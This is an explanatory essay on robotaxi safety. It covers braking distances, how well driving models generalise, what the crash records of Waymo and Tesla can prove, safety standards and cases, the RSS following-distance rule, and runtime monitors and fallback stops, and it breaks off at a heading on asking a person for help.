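With $b = 7$ metres per second squared, Uber's 2018 limit, braking to a stop takes 4.1 metres from 17 mph and 12.8 metres from 30 mph, not counting any delay. The next table adds a half-second delay before the brakes work fully. Its last column shows how fast the car would hit a person who appears 6 metres ahead and stays there.

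| Speed | Braking distance | Distance including half a second's delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.4 m | 3.7 m | No impact |
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | 6.6 m | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 4.1 m | 7.9 m | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 8.9 m | 14.5 m | 24 mph |
| 30 mph | 12.8 m | 19.6 m | 30 mph |

At 30 mph, the car reaches the person before it begins to brake. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 14 mph or less. The Waymo car that hit a girl in Santa Monica was driving at 17 mph, just beyond a school zone with a 15 mph limit. In this example, slowing from 17 to 15 mph would roughly halve the impact speed, but the 6 metres are assumed rather than measured from that crash.

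Whether a crash is "unavoidable" therefore depends on how long before impact one starts considering the car's options. A car at 25 mph can do almost nothing once the person has appeared, but it could have slowed down a few seconds earlier in case the parked cars were hiding someone. Similarly, the Cruise car in San Francisco would probably have stopped in time if it had held its speed at 13.5 mph.

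The planner's objective determines how fast the car drives past parked cars that might hide a child. Driving past 100 metres of them takes about 9 seconds at 25 mph and 16 seconds at 14 mph, so the slower speed adds 7 seconds. More data can improve the estimate of how often children run out on that street at that hour, but it can't determine how low that risk must be to justify the faster speed.

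No reasonable speed would prevent every crash. Someone may step off the kerb 2 metres ahead of a car that is already crawling. Other drivers also hit stopped cars, as in many of the rear-end crashes that Jang studied. A robotaxi can prevent only a few such crashes by driving better.

### Must a new situation end in a crash?

The arguments about unseen kinds have an important weakness, because a car can handle a situation it has never met. Its risk from unseen situations is

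$$\text{risk} = u \times g$$

where $u$ is the unseen probability and $g$ is the share of unseen situations that it handles badly enough to crash. If $u$ is 1% and $g$ is 10%, the car crashes in one situation out of 1,000. With $a = 1.5$, halving $u$ takes eight times the data. Halving $g$ would reduce the risk just as much, and a better model or a more cautious objective might do that without any new recordings.

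Hutter's simple learner has a $g$ of 100%, since it only memorises. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, and notes that a learner able to generalise might follow a different curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies such a learner on artificial data built in layers from a limited set of rules. The learner can work out the rules without seeing every result. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as

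$$P^* = v m^L$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ is the number of ways to expand each symbol and $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose $v$ and $m$ are both 10, there are three layers, and each symbol expands into two others. The rules can then produce 100 million different examples, but the learner needs only on the order of 10,000.

Driving may be partly like this. Zheng and colleagues' model combined familiar skills in scenes missing from its training data, but the models in Fail2Drive did much worse when familiar braking wasn't enough. Zeng and Dong also list failure to generalise from one setting to another as a continuing problem for driving world models. So $g$ is well below 100%, but it seems to depend heavily on what the car has to do.

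Slowing down in unfamiliar scenes can also address many kinds of situation at once. If it prevented a crash in half of Koopman's 100,000 kinds, this one change to the objective would remove 50% of the risk, while a repair for a single kind would remove 0.001%. Waymo's collision tests use a related idea. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo chooses scenarios to represent the skills a car needs when someone else causes a conflict, and doesn't weight them by how often they occur.

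The car must still notice when a scene is unfamiliar, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in such scenes. People are quite good at recognizing unfamiliar situations. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, which suggests that a machine might not need to see every danger either. But a learner driver already has many years of experience with people, objects and weather, and it's unclear how much of this a model can get from internet text and images.

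Generalisation therefore greatly weakens the arguments about unseen situations and about fixing one kind of failure at a time. It helps less when the world changes, because behaviour that used to be right may become wrong, and it can't shorten a car's stopping distance at a given speed.

Robotaxi companies could help settle how far their cars generalise by publishing two numbers for each software release. The first is a Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet in their logs, using categories that an outside group fixed in advance. The second is the share of first encounters with a new kind of surprise that led to a crash or near miss. If that share fell steadily as the training data grew, more data would be teaching the cars to handle new situations. If it stayed the same while the probability of an unseen kind fell, the cars would mostly be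 learning the situations they had already met.

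## What can crash records prove about rare failures?

Waymo's crash record is now long enough to show that its cars crash much less often than human drivers on similar streets, but it can't rule out rare failures. A fault that causes one serious crash per 100 million miles, for example, could still be undiscovered.

### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

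| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

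The result for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, a number inferred from Waymo's percentages, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so one or two missing reports could change the count substantially.

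Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first with results from 7.1 million miles and later with results from 56.7 million. The second paper divided crashes into 11 types, and Waymo reports that the paper found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The 2026 figures come from the same method applied to more miles.

### How is the human benchmark built?

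Waymo gets its data on human crashes from police records and its data on human mileage from government estimates. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach police records, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

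The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if the benchmark counted crashes.

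Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This keeps its crash counts comparable with police records, but if a robotaxi stopped in a bad place and two other cars collided while avoiding it, Waymo wouldn't count the crash.

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% less common. These judgments are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues favored human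 drivers by counting every "maybe" against the robotaxis and not adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes.

The IIHS injury rates for human drivers, which are per million miles, can also test Waymo's benchmark. The third column below shows these rates after applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| Area | IIHS human injury rate | After dividing by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
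|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources agree closely on Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 on San Francisco. Geography probably explains much of this difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems better in principle, but the San Francisco benchmark supplies more than half of all the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If the IIHS rate replaced that benchmark, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 71%, which is still large.

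### Do the other objections hold up?

One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but the injury figures still include the effect of empty cars.

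Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Teoh and colleagues accept that it is also legitimate to compare robotaxis with how well a human could drive. Waymo says nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for those miles.

A study of insurance claims partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found property-damage claims 86% less frequent for Waymo than for newer cars, and injury claims 90% less frequent. Waymo carried out the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent, and the comparison group still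 includes drunk drivers.

David Zipper of MIT has argued that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). He wrote this before the IIHS study came out, but his point still applies to comparisons with professional drivers, because taxi and ride-hailing companies don't publish comparable data. The evidence is also limited because the cars have driven only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

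### What does a record without injuries prove?

Tesla's driverless fleet has reported no injuries at all, but over a much shorter distance. Suppose injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is then

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

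$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of a failure that has not occurred in $n$ independent trials. If the true rate were above $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Tesla's safety report covers 22 January to 18 October 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. The mileages for six cities total 3.11 million, with more than two thirds from Austin. With that mileage, Tesla can claim with 95% confidence only that its cars have no more than about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles (three divided by 3.11 million).

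Tesla also estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. We can use these estimates to calculate the probability that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no crashes.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | Just over 0.5 | About 60% |

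If Tesla's estimates are fair, its driverless cars very probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the record is almost no evidence of how safe they are around pedestrians and cyclists, since most fleets with the average human crash rate would also have hit none. It also doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla's cars would have had about two on average, with a 12% chance of having none.

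The estimates may not be fair, because Tesla's routes are mostly slow. There is also less evidence for each driving condition. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the injury crash rate of one per 38,000 rainy miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have about one injury crash per 342,000 miles overall.

In December 2026, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving. Supervised miles can't be added to a driverless record.

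### Has any fleet driven far enough to judge deaths?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to deaths. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. NHTSA's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

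Waymo has now driven about that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes involving driverless cars between July 2021 and December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Police arrested the speeding driver.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in the Phoenix area and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him. Its driver fled. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* bases its account on the report filed with NHTSA and cites no formal finding of fault. These federal reports don't assign fault, which Waymo calls a legal question.

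Neither death was clearly caused by a mistake in Waymo's software. The second is harder to judge because needless braking by a car can also cause a motorcyclist to hit it from behind. Teoh and colleagues assessed blame themselves for less serious crashes, and judged the Waymo car to be the main or possible main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes.

If these were the only two fatal crashes by June 2026, the upper limit is $6.3/n$ instead of $3/n$, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas were involved in about 2.2. So Waymo's record is just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Its cars drive over four million miles a week, so about another month without a fatal crash would have been enough by this calculation. Waymo says it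 hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. The random error in a count of $k$ deaths is about $\sqrt{k}$, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{k}} = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 96$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which is also RAND's figure. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at its early 2026 rate.

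### Could a dangerous fault still be hidden?

A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a dangerous fault that nobody has found. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash per 100 million miles. The probability that it caused none in Waymo's 271.3 million miles is $e^{-2.713}$, or about 7%. If there were instead ten faults, each causing one serious crash per billion miles, together they would cause serious crashes at the same rate, but each would have a 76% chance of having caused no serious crash in those miles.

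Either way, the ten faults would add about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo could therefore have all of them and still have about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At four million miles a week, the faults would cause about two serious crashes a year.

Some faults don't show up in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses, so these incidents didn't affect its crash rate. According to TecnoAndroid, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, but none of the reported incidents involved a collision. Citations and complaints can reveal such behaviour before anyone is injured.

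### What happens when the software or the city changes?

The rule of three assumes a constant crash rate, but companies keep changing their software and expanding to new places. Waymo combines results from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Combining them is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but the combined results are much weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

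Suppose a release stays in service for ten weeks and drives 40 million miles without a fatal crash. Based on those miles alone, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate on those streets. The fleet could therefore have an excellent long-term record even though nobody could establish the fatal crash rate of any one release.

The same difficulty arises in a new city. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 for Waymo's rate of these crashes per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. On this evidence alone, the cars might be worse than human drivers in Atlanta, although their records elsewhere make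 that unlikely.

It is hard to know how much to rely on those other records. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. But they also note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, and their own study found 68%, even though the technology and service area had changed a great deal. This is good evidence that most of the safety advantage carries over to new software and similar cities. It is much weaker evidence that the advantage extends to freeways, which all these comparisons exclude, or to snow, which Waymo's cities hardly get.

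### How do engineers deal with changing systems?

Engineers use reliability growth models for systems that they repair as failures appear. A common version assumes that the total number of failures after $m$ miles is

$$N(m) = a\,m^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the record, and $b$ is below 1 if the system is improving. The current failure rate is then $bN/m$. If a fleet had 10 failures in its first million miles and 40 by ten million, $b$ is about 0.6. Its average rate is 4 failures per million miles, but its current rate is only about 2.4.

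These models are useful when failures are fairly common and repairs keep working equally well. They can't predict an update that introduces a new fault. Waymo's school bus problem began after a single release, so a curve fitted to earlier data would not have predicted it.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines road miles with evidence gathered before deployment, such as design reviews and simulation. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible crash rate, and those probabilities are very hard to justify. The conservative version requires only a few and assumes the worst about everything else.

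Suppose engineers want to show that the rate is no higher than $p$. Before deployment, they are confident with probability $\theta$ that it is no higher than a stricter target $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ if they are right and just above $p$ if they are wrong. After $n$ miles without an event, their confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

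$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Let $p$ be 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of that. If $\theta$ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death. If $\theta$ is 50%, it takes 273 million, slightly more than the distance needed under the rule of three. Good engineering evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but somebody has to justify the 90%. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to a new software version that engineers believe is better than the old one. The old version's record then counts only to the extent that they have good reasons for that belief.

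Two older papers explain why driving alone is not enough for very strict targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a system that has never failed. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of getting through another $m$ miles after $n$ clean ones is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

On this assumption, after 3.11 million miles without an injury, Tesla would have only a 50% chance of going another 3.11 million miles without one, and about a 9% chance of going another 31 million.

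In the same year, Butler and Finelli looked at aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If such software may fail at most once in a billion hours, showing that it meets this limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli argued that reliability growth models don't avoid the need for such long tests, and neither does running several separately written versions, because engineers can't show that the versions fail independently.

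Matching human drivers is a much easier target. Their rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 2.8 million hours at 30 mph. A large fleet can therefore drive enough miles for its death record to be informative, as Waymo's nearly has. But it drives those miles among the public, so people are exposed to the risk before the evidence is available. To rule out a single fault that causes one death per ten billion miles, Waymo would need about 140 years of driving without a death from that fault.

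### Safer on average, but with different failures

Robotaxis avoid many common human mistakes. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and "have never run off the road into trees". In Waymo's own data, injury crashes involving only its car fell by 97%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, the Waymo was usually the vehicle hit from behind.

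The cars also make mistakes that attentive people rarely make, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over or driving into flood water they have already detected. Supporters of wider use answer that total harm matters more than how strange a crash looks. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state safety offices, said that robotaxis should be judged by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he also complained that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones.

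The numbers support this argument where Waymo already operates. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A hidden fault that causes one serious crash per 100 million miles would have caused fewer than three over that distance. Taking all the cars off the road to avoid the fault would therefore probably lead to more injuries, assuming their passengers then travelled with average drivers.

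Critics can accept this and still object to a particular fault. A low average crash rate is a good reason to keep the service running, but it doesn't justify letting the cars keep passing school buses when the company could fix them or keep them away from bus stops at school times. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", and Fortune notes that matching human safety might not be enough to win public trust. US recall law also requires safety defects to be repaired whatever the fleet's average record, so Waymo had to file recalls even for faults that had caused no reported collisions.

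## What protects a car in a situation its training did not cover?

Developers can't rule out every rare fault from a crash record, so they also need defences that work in situations nobody has recorded. They can put fixed limits on the planner, check whether a scene looks unfamiliar, make the car stop, have it signal a person for help, or keep it away from certain roads and weather. Each defence can prevent crashes without new training data, but nearly all work only if the car detects that something is wrong.

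### Known and unknown dangers

The main standard for situations a car's training did not cover is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that under ISO 26262, a car is implicitly considered safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in the design itself, which Koopman identified in the Cruise crash.

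A design can be insufficient because its specification leaves something out. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a system that can't handle an uncommon freeway sign because the specification omitted it. Uber's design similarly made no allowance for jaywalkers. A design can also be insufficient because of a technical limit, such as the blind spot that hid most of the pedestrian from the Cruise car's lidar.

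ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from the standard:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, in which the car has driven well for years | Deep flood water, which the car detects but drives into |
| Unknown | A new kind of roadside sculpture, which the car passes safely | Before October 2023, a pedestrian thrown into the car's lane by another vehicle |

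Developers can reduce known hazards by changing the system, restricting where it drives or handing control to a person. To reduce unknown hazards, they search for new scenarios, and they use statistical tests to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of each group shows how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. A thousand known scenarios that each cause one crash per 100 billion miles together cause one crash per 100 million miles. A single unknown scenario that causes one crash per ten million miles is ten times as dangerous as all of them combined.

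The standard leaves much to the developer's judgement. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, it suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their frequency. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that neither ISO standard defines "hazardous behavior", although ISO 21448 uses the term often. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and disagree about whether passing a kneeling worker at 20 mph is hazardous.

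### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, is built around safety cases.

For example, a developer might argue that its car will never drag anyone because it stays still after any impact until a person has checked. The developer would need evidence that the car detects light impacts, that the person can see underneath it, and that no other rule can make it move in the meantime. Writing out such an argument might have shown Cruise that its car's decision to pull over depended on a single estimate of where the impact had occurred.

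UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding together the risks from all of a car's hazards, and it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as harm to people. Koopman and Widen write that car makers usually assess hazards one at a time and call a car safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. But if a car has 1,000 hazards and each causes one death per ten billion miles, together they cause ten deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the US rate.

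The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 leaves the writers of the safety case to define "safe". The standard includes long lists of unusual conditions to consider, which should prevent some omissions, but a developer can still leave out a hazard that it did not think of and the standard does not list.

### A rule for following distance

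Some defences limit what the planner may do, however it was trained. The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, states RSS's five common-sense rules mathematically, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited.

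For following another car, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time and then brakes at only $b_{\text{rear}}$, the weakest braking it can count on, while the front car brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time.

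In this example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with $\rho$ at half a second, $a_{\text{acc}}$ at 3 metres per second squared, $b_{\text{rear}}$ at 6 and $b_{\text{front}}$ at 8. The rear car covers up to 10.4 metres before it brakes and 38.5 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 24 metres. The next table shows how the safe gap changes with these assumptions.

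| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 24 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 29 m |
| The rear car takes one second to respond | 41 m |
| The front car stops dead, for example against a fallen boulder | 49 m |
| A slippery road limits the rear car's braking to 3 | 62 m |

If a car keeps the 24-metre gap and any of these changes happens unexpectedly, it may crash even though it obeyed the rule. Always assuming the worst isn't practical either. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. With good brakes on a good surface, the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface, the gap needs to be 695 metres.

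*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that under the rule's assumptions, a car that obeys it doesn't hit the car in front. But the original formula compares only where the two cars stop, and Koopman and colleagues found that it can miss a collision before then if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 3. With half a second's response time and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe gap of about 5 metres, but the cars would collide unless the gap were at least about 19 metres. Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars with Mobileye, funded the study by Koopman and colleagues, which makes the study's criticism more credible than praise would have been.

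RSS is also meant only to keep a car from causing crashes, since a car surrounded by freeway traffic can't prevent others from hitting it. Its formula uses the distance and speed of whatever is ahead, so if the software misses a person or places them in another lane, the car can satisfy the rule and still hit them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with separate sensing systems that each have to detect every object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to validate the sensing. That estimate depends on the systems failing independently, which is hard to show because fog can affect both cameras and lidar.

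Newer versions are designed to adjust the assumptions as conditions change. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), the estimated road grip limits the braking used in the formula, and poor visibility adds a margin to the gap. This should help in rain or fog if the car estimates the grip correctly, but the gap will still be too small if it mistakes ice for wet asphalt.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A runtime monitor is software that checks the driving system while the car is moving. To estimate whether a scene is unfamiliar, it can measure how undecided the planner is between its candidate paths. A common measure is entropy:

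$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of confidence that the planner gives to path $i$. If it gives one path 97% and three others 1% each, $H$ is 0.17. If it gives all four 25%, $H$ is 1.39, and the monitor might slow the car. Other monitors compare several separately trained models, or check whether the camera and lidar agree about what is there.

All of these can miss a danger. A planner that hasn't detected a pedestrian may assign high confidence to driving straight on, and several models trained on the same data may all lack examples of the same kind of scene.

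Making the monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is truly dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 90 dangers, misses ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A less sensitive setting might cut the false alarms to 1,000 but catch only 60 dangers. Which setting is better depends on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph at each of the 10,000 false alarms may be acceptable, but braking hard each time would not be.

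Engineers can also require several warnings in a row before a car responds, which filters out brief errors but can filter out real dangers too. In one simulated scene in *AutoAgent0*, an uncertainty monitor needed three warnings in a row before it could slow the car. It never got three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

*AutoAgent0* adds several defences to a planner without retraining it. A separate detection system describes the scene, and fixed rules check each proposed path against this description for collisions, leaving the road and similar faults. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre from a short list, such as braking, creeping forward, steering round an obstacle or reversing. That manoeuvre must pass the same checks before the car carries it out.

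The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested each version on the Fail2Drive routes:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With an improved scene description as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rule-based checks prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car then often had no acceptable path and stopped. With recovery manoeuvres, it finished more routes but had almost three times as many collisions as the version that only braked. A company that ranked safety first would probably prefer the version that only braked. Replacing the scene description with the simulator's exact record raised success to 90.3%, which suggests that perception remained the main limit.

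On a slightly smaller set of routes, the planner alone succeeded on 63.8%, compared with 55.6% with an RSS check, 46.3% with the uncertainty monitor and 83.8% with the full system. A warning helps only if the rest of the software acts on it, and these results don't test RSS fairly because its braking could replace the planner's path only if it also earned a better overall score. In a scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS check requested braking, but the braking did not score better than the planner's path.

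The vision-language model is also slow. The three models tested took between 4.4 and 8.9 seconds to answer a typical request, and a car at 30 mph covers nearly 60 metres in 4.4 seconds. Such a model may help a stopped car get moving again, but faster software has to do the emergency braking. All the tests were in simulators. The Fail2Drive tests also used extra detectors trained to find pedestrians and obstacles, so some of the improvement there came from training.

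### Where should the car stop?

When the checks leave no acceptable path, the car usually stops or pulls over. No single choice is safe everywhere:

| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | Danger of moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane | A driver behind may not stop in time | The fault may get worse before the next exit |
| Rail crossing | A train may hit the car | Usually small, if there is room beyond the tracks |
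| Person under the car | Small, unless the car is somewhere dangerous | The car drags them |
| In front of a fire station | The car blocks fire engines | Usually small |

A driver at 65 mph on a freeway who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 118 metres to stop. A robotaxi that stops just round a bend may leave the driver behind it less room than that. A car on a rail crossing should normally clear the tracks even if one of its sensors is failing, because a train can't steer and takes much longer to stop than a car.

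The engineering term for the stopped state, "minimal risk condition", can be misleading. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, and that the standard defining the term is not presented as covering safety. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach such a condition.

Cautious stops can also endanger people far from the car. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, though nobody has definitively shown that the interference harmed anyone. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

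For a better fallback, the car needs to plan before anything goes wrong. It can wait to enter a rail crossing until there is room on the far side, and on a freeway it can keep track of the next hard shoulder. *AutoAgent0* describes an earlier method that chooses only paths from which a fallback remains possible. Planning ahead could prevent many bad stops, but the car still has to recognise the tracks or the shoulder, and it may need the fallback because it has misread the scene.

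The rules can also conflict. If a car hits someone on a rail crossing, it should determine where the person is and whether a train is coming before choosing to stay or move. A human may have to make that choice, if there is time to ask one.

### Asking a person for help

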